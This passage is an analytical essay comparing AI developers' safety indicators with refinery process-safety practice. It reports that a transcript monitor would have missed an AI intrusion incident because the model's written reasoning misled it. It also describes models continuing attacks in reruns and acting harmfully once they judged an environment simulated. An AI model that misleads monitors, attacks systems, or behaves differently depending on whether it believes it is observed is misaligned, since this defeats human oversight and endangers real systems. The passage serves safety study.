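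A model can also interfere with the measurement. Anthropic tested new software for reviewing transcripts and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the software to conclude that no real systems were involved. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it. At a refinery, the nearest equivalent is a manager or operator who makes the records look better, but an inspector can still measure the pipe.

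Finally, nobody can test whether any of AI developers' indicators predicts a disaster, because developers have had only a handful of intrusions and no disaster comparable to Texas City. Even the 53 serious accidents that Elliott and colleagues studied were too few to detect a moderate link reliably. The absence of disasters is also weak evidence of safety, because the most capable agents are so new.

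Developers have an advantage over refineries in studying near misses. Anthropic could restart its models from chosen points in the transcripts and change the evidence they were given, whereas nobody can rerun the five minutes before a refinery explosion to see whether a working alarm would have changed the outcome. One model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so the original outcome was partly luck. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

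A developer could rerun a harmless event enough times to estimate how often it would have turned out badly, which BP could not do for any of the eight earlier incidents at its blowdown drum. The estimates might still be wrong for real conditions. When Anthropic tested the newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.
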